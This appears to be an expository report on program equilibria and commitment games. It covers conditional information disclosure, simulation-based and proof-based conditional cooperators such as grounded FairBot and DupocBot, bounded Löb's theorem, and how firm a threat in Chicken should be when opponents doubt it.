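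### Not knowing what the opponent wants

A player may know its opponent's policy exactly and still not know how strong the opponent is or what outcomes it prefers. Economists call such facts private information, and they call a player's private information its type. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies how conditional commitments can help when players don't know each other's types.

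In their main example, two countries are close to war over some territory. Country 1 proposes a division, and Country 2 can accept it or fight. Country 1 doesn't know whether Country 2's army is weak or strong. Suppose the territory is worth 1, a war costs each side 0.1, and Country 2 would win 30% of the time if it is weak and 80% if it is strong. A weak Country 2 can expect 0.2 from fighting and a strong one 0.7, so each will accept an offer of at least that much.

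Country 1 can offer 0.7 and keep 0.3 for certain. It can also offer 0.2, which earns it 0.8 if Country 2 is weak but leads to a war worth 0.1 to Country 1 if Country 2 is strong. The low offer is better for Country 1 on average if the chance that Country 2 is strong is less than 5/7. If Country 1 makes the low offer and Country 2 is strong, they fight a war that both would have avoided if Country 1 had known Country 2's strength.

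In many games where players can prove their private information, those with good news reveal it, others treat silence as bad news, and all the information comes out. Here, a strong Country 2 refuses to let inspectors confirm its strength, because they would also discover which of two places is its weak point. Without an inspection, Country 1 would have to guess the location, and it would not risk a surprise attack because a wrong guess would hurt it more than a right one would help. After an inspection, a strong Country 2 would get an offer of 0.7, which is no more than it expects from a war, and would suffer the surprise attack as well.

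DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. Each country submits a commitment that depends on the other's. Country 2 commits to admit the inspectors only if Country 1's commitment rules out a surprise attack and guarantees an agreed division, such as one that gives Country 2 0.75 if it is strong and 0.25 if it is weak. If Country 1 submits anything else, it learns nothing and Country 2 rejects its offers. When Country 2 is strong, it gets 0.75 instead of the 0.7 it would get from war, and Country 1 gets 0.25 instead of 0.1.

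They prove that commitments of this kind can sustain any feasible payoffs, as long as every type of every player expects at least as much as it could secure while the others punish it. The punishing players must hide their own information from the player they are punishing, who could otherwise use it against them. In an earlier model by Forges, players could make conditional commitments but could not prove their types, so an agreement also had to give no player a reason to lie about their type. The division above would not work in that model, because a weak Country 2 would claim to be strong and collect 0.75. With inspections, Country 2 can refuse to reveal its type but cannot fake it.

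The proof uses commitments that recognise only one exact set of partners, as CliqueBot does. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also construct a program that simulates the others and checks whether they disclose their information and keep to the agreement. Like simpler programs that simulate each other, it occasionally discloses and cooperates without checking, so that the simulations end. All the copies do this at the same moments because they share a source of random numbers. The program cannot detect whether it is in a simulation, so it cannot behave differently in the real game. If it skips the check 1% of the time, a player who departs from the agreement gains at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game.

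One practical difficulty is that a program's code may contain the information its owner wants to keep private. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that copies of the programs could inspect each other inside a secure box, which would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything another player had refused to disclose. Players would also need proof that the code they read is the code that will run. Neural networks trained by different developers might not be able to interpret each other's commitments.

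Conditional disclosure would not protect the TDT programs in Dai's game, because it requires each player to read its opponent's commitment before revealing anything. Players who could do that would already know whether they were facing a defector.

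## What if a player cannot finish working out what the other will do?

A player who can read the opponent's code may still lack the time to work out what that code will do. The player can run the program or search for a proof about its behavior. Neither method always produces an answer, so a conditional cooperator needs a rule for what to do when it has no answer.

### Running the opponent's program

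The simplest approach is to run the opponent's program and copy its action. But if both programs do this, neither ever finishes, because each simulation starts another.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) describes a program that escapes this loop, the ε-grounded FairBot. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at the opponent. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates without simulating its opponent, and every program earlier in the chain copies that result. The chain contains (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average, which is 9 if ε is 10% and 99 if it is 1%.

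DefectBot benefits whenever the grounded FairBot cooperates outright. It gets T with probability ε and P otherwise, for an average of

εT + (1 − ε)P.

A player who submits a grounded FairBot instead gets R, so conditional cooperation pays as long as

ε < (R − P)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, DefectBot averages 1 + 2ε, which is 1.2 if ε is 10% and 1.02 if it is 1%. The value of ε must be below one half, and a smaller ε reduces what defectors gain but makes the program slower.

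This limit applies when the opponent is certain to be a grounded FairBot. In a mixed population, ε acts as the false acceptance rate in Gauthier's condition, with a recognition rate of 1. If half the players are grounded FairBots and the rest are DefectBots, ε must be below 1/3. If only a tenth are grounded FairBots, it must be below 1/11. A programmer can lower ε by using more computing time, whereas people who judge each other by facial expressions can't change their error rate.

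In Chicken, DefectBot averages only 3ε, which is less than a cooperator gets if ε is below two thirds. But an opponent can gain by defecting occasionally. Suppose ε is 10% and a driver submits a program that drives on 3% of the time and otherwise swerves. The program draws new random numbers each time it runs, so its action in a simulation doesn't reveal its action in the real game. The grounded FairBot therefore retaliates in 2.7% of games, but rarely in those where the program drives on. The driver gains one point by driving on and loses one when the grounded FairBot retaliates, and the two seldom crash. The driver therefore averages slightly more than the 2 points from mutual swerving, so mutual swerving is not quite an equilibrium. The same strategy fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma because each retaliation takes away two points.

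### Catching an opponent that defects only sometimes

A program can catch more of these occasional defections by running several simulations. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives an example in which one player has $3 and can keep it or send it to a second player. If sent, the money doubles to $6, and the second player can keep it all or return $4. Suppose the first player's program simulates the second player's program once and sends the money if the simulation returns $4. The second player then does best by keeping everything a quarter of the time, which earns it $2.25 on average instead of the $2 it would get by always returning $4. If the first player's program runs two separate simulations and requires both to return $4, keeping everything even occasionally lowers the second player's average.

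Here the second player's program can return the money without simulating anyone. If both programs ran two simulations, each simulation that didn't cooperate outright would start two more, so the number of simulations could keep growing. With a 10% chance of cooperating outright (ε), the programs would finish only about 11% of the time. The same problem arises in three-player games if each program simulates both of the others.

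Cooper and colleagues solve this by controlling the random numbers that simulated programs receive. Each program starts with a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. If the first number is below ε, the program acts without simulating anyone. Otherwise it simulates all the programs, including itself, and gives each of them the same sequence with the first number removed. If the others work the same way, all the simulations stop when they reach the first number below ε.

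A program can also remove more than one number to find out what the others would have done at an earlier step. In effect, the programs play an imaginary repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round, and only the last round counts. They can therefore use strategies from repeated games, such as defecting forever against any program that has defected once.

The outcomes that simulation can sustain depend on whether the players share a source of random numbers. Cooper and colleagues prove that if they do, simulating programs can sustain any average payoffs the players could reach together, as long as each player gets more than it could secure while the others punish it. Apart from borderline cases, this range is at least as wide as the one Tennenholtz's exact-copy programs allow, and the simulating programs don't need identical texts.

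Without a shared source of random numbers, each program has to run its simulations on its own. Two players who simulate a third may then get different results and fail to punish it together. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, three pirates have 30 gold pieces, and each gets 10 if they all cooperate. A pirate who defects can take 14 and leave the cooperators with nothing. The other two can prevent this only if both hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9.

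Suppose the first pirate defects three quarters of the time. The other two each detect this in at most three quarters of their simulations, and not always at the same time, so they often fail to hire lawyers together. The first pirate still averages 10.75, or about 10.66 if the other two punish by defecting instead, and both are more than 10. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs which learn about each other only by simulation cannot sustain full cooperation here without shared random numbers.

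The problem disappears in games where each action adds a fixed amount to every player's payoff, as in this report's Prisoner's Dilemma but not in Chicken. In such games, programs with separate random numbers can sustain any payoffs that players can reach by acting independently, again provided that each player gets more than it could secure while being punished.

### Searching for a proof with a limit

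DupocBot avoids endless simulation by searching for a proof, and it stops after checking every proof of up to k symbols. Löb's theorem guarantees that a proof of mutual cooperation exists between two FairBots, but not that it is short enough for two DupocBots to find. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two DupocBots would do. All of them answered incorrectly at first, mostly because they expected both searches to end without finding a proof.

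Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem that takes proof length into account. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "two DupocBots with limit k cooperate". Suppose the axioms prove that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, then p(k) is true. Then, by the theorem, p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols whenever k is large enough.

DupocBot meets this condition by design. If there is a proof of at most k symbols that both programs cooperate, both find it and cooperate. Two DupocBots therefore cooperate once k is high enough.

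One general argument of fixed length covers every large k, and adapting it to a particular k mainly requires writing out that number. In binary, a limit of a million takes 20 digits and a limit of a billion takes 30. The proof grows by only a few symbols each time the limit doubles, so it fits within any large enough limit.

The hardest part of Löb's argument is proving from the axioms that a certain statement has a short proof, which means checking that short proof step by step. Critch assumed that this checking would not lengthen the proof too much. Duclaux and colleagues later proved that the length grows no faster than a fixed power of the original length. This is enough because the argument only has to check proofs far shorter than k.

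The theorem doesn't give the threshold. When the limit is below it, two DupocBots defect and get 1 each, as two DefectBots would. In Gauthier's terms, DupocBot's false acceptance rate is zero at every limit, and its recognition rate with other DupocBots rises to 1 once the limit is high enough. A player with a low limit can therefore miss the gains from cooperation, but is never exploited by a defector.

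The two players don't need to choose the same limit or write the same code. Critch proved that two programs will cooperate if both have high enough limits, each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and each searches further when the opponent's code is longer.

Checking every proof would take far too long, since the number of candidates grows exponentially with their length. But the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) notes that two DupocBots would finish almost immediately if they tried the proof of their own mutual cooperation first.

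### What a failed search means

DupocBot defects if it finds no proof that its opponent will cooperate. The opponent might be about to defect, or it might be about to cooperate when proving so would take too long. CupodBot instead looks for a proof that its opponent will defect, and cooperates if it finds none.

CupodBot's rule is dangerous for a player with little computing power. Critch and colleagues describe a CupodBot that can check proofs of at most 10 characters. That is too short for a proof that DefectBot defects, so CupodBot cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it would find the proof and defect.

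DupocBot exploits CupodBot at every limit the two share, so raising that limit does not protect CupodBot. Neither program can prove within the limit what the other will do, so each falls back on its default, and CupodBot cooperates while DupocBot defects. Critch and colleagues conjectured this result in 2022. They couldn't rely on the symmetry between the two programs to prove it, because the proof system might treat the two actions differently. Duclaux and colleagues settled the question in 2026 with a proof system in which swapping the names of the actions turns any proof into another of the same length.

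Critch and colleagues think the choice of default also matters for institutions that let others inspect their rules. Two companies might be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. If they became more transparent, each might correctly predict that the other would defect, and so defect too. The researchers suggest that such institutions adopt a policy like DupocBot's before becoming more transparent.

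DupocBot can also make mistakes. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program called CupodTrollBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent's code is CupodBot's, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Against DupocBot, this search fails and CupodTrollBot cooperates. But to prove that CupodTrollBot will cooperate, DupocBot has to prove that the search will fail. If both programs are limited to proofs of at most k symbols, DupocBot has to prove within that limit that no proof within the limit exists for the false statement that DupocBot's code is CupodBot's.

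Programs cannot always prove within their limit that a search for a proof fails. For example, suppose a program searches for a proof that it will defect, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. It cannot find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be wrong, so the search fails and the program defects. If programs could always prove within their limit that such a search fails, they could also prove that this program defects. The program would then find that proof, which is impossible.

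Whether DupocBot's proof about CupodTrollBot fits within its length limit depends on an unsolved problem in logic. The problem is whether the axioms can prove, in about n symbols, that no proof of up to n symbols leads to a contradiction. If the proof fits, the two programs cooperate and get 2 each. If it doesn't, DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodTrollBot gets 0.

DupocBot's owner would gain from this mistake, but CupodTrollBot's owner could avoid it by writing a simpler program that compares the opponent's text directly with CupodBot's. This comparison would need no proof search and would be easy to verify. Critch and colleagues point out that DupocBot rewards only cooperation it can verify, so other players have a reason to make their programs easy to understand. Giving CupodTrollBot a much lower limit on its proof search would also help, because DupocBot could then prove that the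 search fails, so a player can sometimes gain by having less computing power.

The same open problem affects PrudentBot's test of how its opponent would treat DefectBot. If the opponent is DupocBot or another PrudentBot, PrudentBot must again prove that a search fails. Its extra axiom lets it do so when searches are unlimited, but with a limit the proof may be too long. Duclaux and colleagues find that a PrudentBot with the same limit as its opponent might defect against DupocBot and even against copies of itself. Until someone solves the problem, DupocBot is the safer choice for a player with limited time, although it earns one point less than PrudentBot against CooperateBot.

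A search can also succeed for an unexpected reason. DIMCID, another program from Critch and colleagues, defects if it can prove the statement "if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent will defect." Duclaux and colleagues proved that DIMCID defects against everyone, as DefectBot does, once its limit is high enough. Critch and colleagues had expected it to cooperate with CooperateBot. In logic, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false, so a proof that DIMCID defects would also prove the statement DIMCID looks for. DIMCID would find that proof and defect, so by Löb's theorem it does defect, against any opponent.

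### Do programs that use different methods cooperate?

Two players who write conditional cooperators independently may choose different methods. Oesterheld studied four programs that don't require matching texts: the grounded FairBot, DupocBot, PrudentBot and CIMCIC. CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. The proof is trivial against an exact copy, because both halves of the statement are the same.

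Oesterheld proved that any two of the four cooperate with each other, and that every such pair is an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, as long as ε is small enough and PrudentBot is slightly more lenient. CliqueBot cooperates with none of the four.

DupocBot and the grounded FairBot cooperate with each other because copying an opponent's action has much the same effect as being its copy. If there is a proof that the grounded FairBot will cooperate, DupocBot finds it and cooperates. The grounded FairBot then cooperates too, since it either cooperates outright or copies DupocBot. Its cooperation therefore follows from being provable, and by Löb's theorem this means that a proof exists. CIMCIC needs to prove even less, only that the grounded FairBot will cooperate if CIMCIC does, which follows from the grounded FairBot's code.

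The grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so PrudentBot has to tolerate opponents that sometimes do this. Oesterheld's version requires an opponent to defect against DefectBot with at least a set probability, which must be no higher than 1 − ε. If ε were 5% and PrudentBot required 99%, PrudentBot would defect against the grounded FairBot, which would still cooperate 5% of the time.

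Players can therefore choose whichever method suits their opponents. Simulation requires only that a program can run its opponent, so it is more practical against a large neural network, about which it may be impossible to prove anything useful. Proofs work better when the code is simple, and they don't need the small chance, ε, of unconditional cooperation that defectors can exploit. As Oesterheld and the interviewer agreed in Filan, simulation also takes longer as ε gets smaller, a delay that the proof of mutual cooperation avoids.

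Oesterheld's results mostly ignore limits on proof length. Critch and colleagues had already proved that DupocBot and CIMCIC cooperate when both have high enough limits. But if all the programs have the same limit, it is uncertain whether PrudentBot cooperates with either of them, because that depends on the unsolved problem about proof length.

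## How firmly must a player threaten to defect when the threat may be doubted?

An opponent may understand a player's policy perfectly and still doubt that the player will stick to it. This matters mainly in Chicken, where carrying out the threat means getting a payoff of 0 instead of 1. A player may therefore prefer to threaten only some chance of a crash, and must decide how large that chance should be.

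Mennen (2010) raised the problem in *A paradox in timeless decision theory* for TDT players who can deduce each other's strategies. A TDT player who meets an unconditional defector does best to swerve and take 1. The other player can foresee this, so that player apparently does best to become an unconditional defector, and if both reason this way they crash. Mennen's practical example is a country that demands tribute from a rival and threatens war. If peace is worth 2 to each country, the tribute is worth 1, and war costs each country 2, the payoffs are those of Chicken.

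One commenter saw no paradox, because two TDT players with the same incentives will make the same choice, and both swerving is better than both crashing. Another thought that TDT isn't always the best reply to a TDT player, so the theory needs precautions against exploiters, such as a commitment to defect against defectors.

### The one-third threshold

Suppose a player swerves if it expects the opponent to swerve, and drives on with probability p if it expects the opponent to drive on. An opponent who knows this gets 2 by swerving. By driving on, it gets 3 if the player gives way and 0 if they crash, for an average of 3(1 − p). Swerving is better for the opponent when

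p > 1/3.

With other payoffs, p must exceed (T − R)/(T − P).

A commenter on Mennen's post proposed setting p just above one third. If the opponent drives on anyway, the player averages almost 2/3 instead of the 0 it would get by always crashing. Mennen replied that under perfect information, any p above one third works equally well. The opponent swerves, so the player never has to carry out the threat, and both players get 2.

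The economist Thomas Schelling had worked out the general case half a century earlier in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960). He points out that people have to carry out a promise if it works, but a threat only if it fails. Someone who promises more than necessary therefore wastes the excess, while someone who threatens more than necessary loses nothing if the opponent complies.

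Daniel Ellsberg studied threats from the victim's side. In one of his examples, a New York bank teller handed over $3,420 to a woman with a glass that she said contained acid. Casselman, in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, explains that a victim should comply if the chance of punishment exceeds a "critical risk". If the victim loses 20 by complying, 100 if punished for resisting and nothing if resistance goes unpunished, the critical risk is one fifth. In Chicken, an opponent gives up one point by swerving and three by crashing, so the critical risk is one third.

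The worse a crash would be, the less likely it has to be to deter a driver from refusing to swerve. In an example from *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, a driver gets 5 for driving on while the other swerves, −1 for swerving while the other drives on, and −100 for a crash. The two drivers could average 2 each by tossing a coin to decide who swerves. If one refuses to follow the coin toss and drives on, the other can swerve 97% of the time and still leave the aggressor with less than 2 on average.

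An opponent can also defect only partly. In *Optimal Threats*, Brams and Kilgour (1987) analyse a version of Chicken in which players choose how far to defect, and the player who defected less can retaliate. In the equilibrium they find most convincing, neither player defects but both threaten to retaliate. In some cases, the threatened retaliation is more than proportionate to small defections and less than proportionate to large ones.

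A calculation with the standing payoffs gives a similar pattern. If an opponent drives on with probability x, and the player sees x but not the move itself, the player deters the opponent by driving on with a probability above x/(1 + 2x). This threshold is just over 8% when the opponent has a 10% chance of driving on, and just over 33% when the opponent is certain to drive on.

### When the opponent suspects a bluff

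Mennen adds in a comment that the choice of p matters when the opponent's beliefs are only roughly accurate. The opponent may think the player will probably follow its policy but might lose its nerve and swerve.

Mennen gave no figures for this case, but they follow from the payoffs. If the opponent assigns a probability δ to the player's backing down, it expects to get 3δ + 3(1 − δ)(1 − p) by driving on, or 3 − 3p(1 − δ). This is less than 2 when

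p > 1/(3(1 − δ)).

| Opponent's doubt (δ) | p must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 |
| Above 2/3 | No p is high enough |

An opponent whose doubt exceeds two thirds will drive on even if the player is certain to crash. The player then averages 1 − p, so a firmer threat makes the outcome worse.

A player that knew δ could set p just high enough. More often, it knows only that some opponents are more sceptical than others. Suppose their doubts are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A threat of p then deters a share 1 − 1/(3p) of them, provided that p is above one third. The player gets 2 from each opponent it deters and averages 1 − p against the rest, for an overall average of

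5/3 − 1/(3p).

This rises with p, so the player should threaten a certain crash. That threat deters two thirds of opponents and gives the player an average payoff of 4/3. Without a threat, every opponent drives on and the player gets 1. Any threat with p below one half averages less than 1, because it deters too few opponents to make up for the crashes it causes.

### Opponents that no threat can deter

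The advice is the opposite if threats fail because some opponents are beyond their reach. Suppose that a share u of opponents drive on whatever the player does, while the rest know its policy and believe it. Any p above one third deters all those who can be deterred, and the player's average is

2(1 − u) + u(1 − p), or 2 − u − up.

A higher p now lowers the average, because it adds crashes without deterring anyone else. The player should choose the lowest p that deters.

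The table gives the player's average payoff under both assumptions, with one opponent in five always driving on in the last column:

| p | Doubts spread evenly | One in five always drives on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no threat) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Just above 1/3 | 0.67 | 1.73 |
| 1/2 | 1.00 | 1.70 |
| 2/3 | 1.17 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.60 |

The player loses only 0.13 points here by choosing p = 1 when opponents don't doubt the threat, but 0.67 by choosing a p just above one third when they do. The lower p becomes more attractive as undeterrable opponents become more common. If they make up 60% of the total, a p just above one third averages 1.2 points and p = 1 only 0.8, which is less than the player gets by making no threat. Threatening with p = 1 is worthwhile only if their share, u, is below one half, while the lowest effective threat is worthwhile until u reaches three quarters.

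Schelling reached the same general conclusion, that a player may do well to threaten a chance of punishment even where threatening certain punishment isn't worthwhile. The argument assumes that the risk of failure doesn't depend on the size of the threat. This is plausible if the message might not get through, or if the opponent has already committed itself. It is also plausible if burglars either steal for money and are easy to deter, or steal for fun and ignore the risk. But if burglars differ by degrees, a greater chance of punishment deters more of them, so the assumption fails.

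A player may well face both opponents who doubt the threat and opponents who can't be deterred. If a share u of opponents always drive on and the others' doubts are spread evenly, the player should threaten a certain crash when u is below one quarter and make no threat when u is above it, so no p between 0 and 1 is ever best. When u is 10%, threatening a certain crash gives the player an average payoff of 1.2.

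Opponents may also differ in how much they gain by defecting. One that gets 6 instead of 3 for driving on alone is deterred only by a threat above two thirds. If the player raises p from one third to two thirds, it gets 2 instead of 2/3 against each such opponent, a gain of 4/3. It loses 1/3 of a point against each opponent that always drives on. The firmer threat is therefore better if there is more than one opponent with the higher payoff for every four that always drive on.

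*How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* recommends never giving in when the opponent's payoffs are completely unknown. One reader objected that a driver should obviously swerve for a rolling boulder, which has no payoffs, and that swerving for boulders gives other players a reason to make themselves look like boulders. The author replied that one should swerve for a natural boulder but not for one that somebody created to extract a concession. This is sensible if the player can tell them apart. A player that can't must use the same p against both, and refusing ever to give in may then be much too firm.

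### When the player misreads its opponent

So far, the player has always predicted correctly whether the opponent would drive on. Suppose instead that its predictions are right with probability q, whatever the opponent does. An opponent who drives on then gets 3 − 3qp on average, because the player retaliates only when it has seen the defection coming. An opponent who swerves gets 2 − (1 − q)p, because the player sometimes mistakes it for a defector and drives on. The threat deters if

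p > 1/(4q − 1).

If predictions are right 90% of the time, p must exceed 0.38. At 75%, it must exceed 0.5. At 50%, even p = 1 only leaves the opponent indifferent.

Schelling compares mistaken punishment to a watchdog that bites innocent visitors as well as trespassers. If making the dog more ready to bite trespassers also makes it more ready to bite visitors, its owner has a reason to keep it mild. Schelling assumes that accidental punishment hurts both sides, but in Chicken a player who drives on by mistake against a swerving opponent gets 3. With q at 75% and p at 1, opponents still swerve, and the player averages 2.25 while opponents average 1.75. A player therefore has little incentive to correct such errors, unless they become so frequent that opponents no longer gain by swerving.

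### Making the threat believable

When an opponent may doubt the threat, reducing that doubt may help more than raising p. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), a lecture from 1959, lists four main ways to make a costly threat plausible. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up something it will forfeit if it backs down, leave the victim unsure of what would be rational, or appear irrational. A forfeit changes the threatener's payoffs. If a driver in the standing example forfeits more than one point by giving way to a defector, crashing becomes the better choice, and the opponent has no reason to expect a bluff.

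Without some such device, an opponent can reasonably doubt the threat. Zagare, in *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, calls a threat credible only if carrying it out would be rational, which it never is in Chicken. He objects that modeling nuclear deterrence as Chicken requires players to be rational when others deter them but irrational when they threaten mutual destruction. In his own theory, only some players prefer conflict to giving in. These players have the payoff order of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so their threats need no further support. In the standing example, an opponent who thinks the player has this preference with a probability of more than one third would swerve even if the player made no commitment.

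Gauthier argued that a player can deter others without committing itself beforehand. Brams and Kilgour, in *Optimal Deterrence*, reply that his argument works only if a prior commitment ensures that the player will carry out its threats, because empty threats invite attack. Binmore and Gauthier had the same dispute about cooperation, but the player has more to lose in Chicken, where carrying out a threat that failed to deter leads to the worst outcome.

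A player may not need a credible threat if the opponent is unwilling to fight. In one of Zagare's games, a challenger makes a demand, a defender resists or concedes, and a challenger who meets resistance can still back down. If both would rather give in than fight, the defender can foresee that the challenger will back down, and so will resist. The challenger therefore does better to make no demand. If the challenger would rather fight than back down, the defender concedes. This reasoning depends on the order of moves. In Chicken, the two drivers choose at the same moment, so neither can swerve after seeing what the other does.

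A deliberately uncertain threat is also harder to believe. Schelling observes that a player who says only that it *may* act admits that it has kept the power to decide. If it then does nothing, the opponent can't tell whether the player left the matter to chance or lost its nerve. Schelling's solution is to leave the outcome to something outside the player's control. A limited war, for example, creates a risk of general war that neither side can remove, and the threat remains believable even if no general war occurs the first time. In a program game, a player can put the outcome outside its control by using visible code that draws a random number.

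When the opponent can't see the source of the randomness, setting p barely above one third is risky. A threat with p = 0.4 works if the opponent's doubt is 10% but fails if it is 20%, while a threat with p = 1 works until the doubt reaches two thirds.

### Unconditional defection

Mennen wrote that when beliefs are only approximately right, it may be better "to commit to always defecting anyway". In context, this means always defecting against an expected defector (p = 1). Such a player still swerves when it expects the opponent to swerve. Two such players who predict each other correctly get 2 each, whereas two unconditional defectors crash.

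If the opponent yields with probability s, an unconditional defector averages 3s, which is more than the 2 from mutual cooperation only when s is above two thirds. An opponent who follows the conditional policy yields to a defector with probability 1 − p, so unconditional defection beats mutual cooperation against that opponent exactly when p is below one third. A worse crash makes unconditional defection riskier. *Explanation of Game of Chicken by comparing it to Prisoners Dilemma* uses payoffs of 1 for defecting alone, 0 for mutual cooperation and −10 for a crash. With those payoffs, the opponent must yield more than ten times out of eleven for unconditional defection to do better than mutual cooperation.

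Doubt also hurts unconditional defection more than a conditional threat. An opponent gets 1 by yielding to an unconditional defector and 2 by complying with a conditional threat. If the opponent thinks the player will back down with probability δ when challenged, it expects 3δ from driving on. It therefore yields to an unconditional defector only if δ is below one third, but complies with a conditional threat to defect with certainty if δ is below two thirds. If δ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, unconditional defection earns 1 on average and the conditional threat earns 4/3.

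When nobody doubts the player, unconditional defection does better than a conditional threat. Suppose again that a share u of opponents always drive on, and that the rest believe the player and choose their best reply. Unconditional defection then averages 3(1 − u), while the lowest effective conditional threat averages about 2 − 4u/3, so unconditional defection does better when u is below 60%.

In this calculation, the other opponents only adjust to the player's policy. But they could commit themselves too. A commenter on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* pointed out that a threatener and its target have the same incentive to adopt a policy that ignores what the other does. If more than a third of the believing opponents refused to yield, unconditional defection would earn less than mutual cooperation, even if no opponents were undeterrable.

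## Can a player gain by committing to defection first?

Committing to defect unconditionally helps a driver in Chicken only if the other driver responds by swerving, and a driver who has already made the same commitment won't. Each driver therefore wants the other to take its commitment as given. When players predict each other, acting earlier doesn't secure this advantage, because an opponent can predict a choice and respond to it before it is made.

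### Who is first when players simulate each other?

In the 2009 exchange that produced the three-player game with two TDT programs and an outsider, Wei Dai proposed ordering players by who can simulate whom. Suppose Alice has Bob's source code and enough computing power to work out what he will do, but Bob can't do the same for her. Bob is then logically first, even if Alice acts earlier in time, because he can treat her action as depending on his, while she has to take his action as a fact.

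In Chicken, Bob should drive on. Alice works out that he will, so she swerves to get 1 instead of 0. Bob gets 3 because he has less computing power than Alice.

Yudkowsky thought something must be wrong here, because a rational player should never regret having more computing power or knowledge, since it can leave the extra unused. Dai answered that leaving it unused may not help Alice. If Bob reasons as she does, he may also decide to think less, and if he can't check how much she is thinking, he has no reason to believe she has stopped. A player who plainly lacks the computing power has neither problem. Yudkowsky replied that the core of TDT's reasoning takes very little computation, so he saw no reason for players to compete at being stupid.

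Moving second can also be an advantage. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who knows the opponent's move can always win, and an army benefits from knowing the enemy's plans. Being logically first helps only when the opponent's best reply is the one the first player wants.

### The demand game

Vladimir Slepnev described a game of this kind in 2011, and *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* discusses it along with a smaller version. A human and a powerful predictor each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. The human, who knows little about the predictor except that it predicts very well, writes 9. The predictor foresees this and writes 1, since any other number would earn it nothing.

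The predictor's best reply to any number h the human writes is 10 − h, so the human gets h without having to simulate anything. The highest safe demand is 9. If the human wrote 10, the predictor would get nothing whatever it wrote, so it would have no reason to write 0.

An updateless predictor that follows a standard version of UDT still takes the remaining dollar, because these versions disregard only what a player observes, not what it calculates. Once it has calculated that the human will write 9, it treats that number as settled. If it instead had a policy of always writing 5, a human who knew this would write 5 too. A *logically updateless* player would choose its policy as if it had not yet done the calculation. In 2023, Dai still regarded the design of such a player as an open problem.

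In the smaller version, the numbers run from 0 to 3, so the real choice is between 1 and 2. If both players write 1, they get 1 each. If both write 2, they get nothing. If one writes 1 and the other writes 2, each gets the number it wrote. A commenter pointed out that, despite the title, this game is closer to Chicken than to the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the best reply to an aggressive opponent is to yield.

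The prediction doesn't have to be perfect. Writing 1 always earns 1, and writing 2 earns 2 if the opponent foresees it and yields, so writing 2 is better when the opponent's predictions are right more than half the time. The threshold is the same in the standing version of Chicken. If an opponent predicts correctly with probability q and makes its best reply to its prediction, driving on averages 3q and swerving averages q + 2(1 − q), or 2 − q, so driving on is better when q is above one half.

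Commenters disagreed about whether stupidity is what wins these games. One noted that a rock resting on an accelerator pedal beats any intelligent driver at Chicken. Another objected that a rock has nothing to lose, so it can't win. A third observed that the outcome would be the same if the human showed the number and left the room. This last comparison seems the most useful, because the human benefits from the predictor no longer being able to influence the number.

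### Defecting first in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The gain disappears if the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The table gives the payoff of a player who is logically first against two kinds of opponent. A best replier predicts the player's action and chooses the reply that gives itself the highest payoff. An imitator predicts the action and copies it.

| First player's action | Dilemma, best replier | Dilemma, imitator | Chicken, best replier | Chicken, imitator |
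|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Defect | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both kinds of opponent respond to defection by defecting, so a player who commits to defection first gets a payoff of 1, which any player can get without committing first. The player can get more only if its opponents don't respond to its choice. The TDT programs in Dai's three-player game don't, because they can't tell which opponent they have drawn.

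When opponents predict more accurately, an aggressive player does better in Chicken, because an opponent who plays the best reply yields more reliably. But a defector who faces imitators in the Prisoner's Dilemma does worse, because they defect in return more reliably.

Extra computing power can hurt both players. Dai imagined two similar players who move one after the other in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the second can simulate the first completely, it knows the first player's move before choosing. Its own choice no longer affects that move, so it defects. The first player expects this and defects too, so each gets 1 instead of 2.

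A player can still gain by committing first in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the commitment has to be conditional. Suppose the first player commits to cooperate 55% of the time with an opponent whose policy is to always cooperate, and to defect against everyone else. An opponent that reads this commitment gets 1.1 by accepting it and 1 by refusing. If the opponent accepts, the first player gets 2.45, more than the 2 from full cooperation. If both players commit to such terms, neither accepts the other's, and each gets 1.

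### Responding to offers but not to threats

Yudkowsky replied to Dai that both players want to be logically first, and that this is a strong reason to think neither will be. He suggested that the solution might resemble a game in which both players choose simultaneously and randomise, but he had not worked this out.

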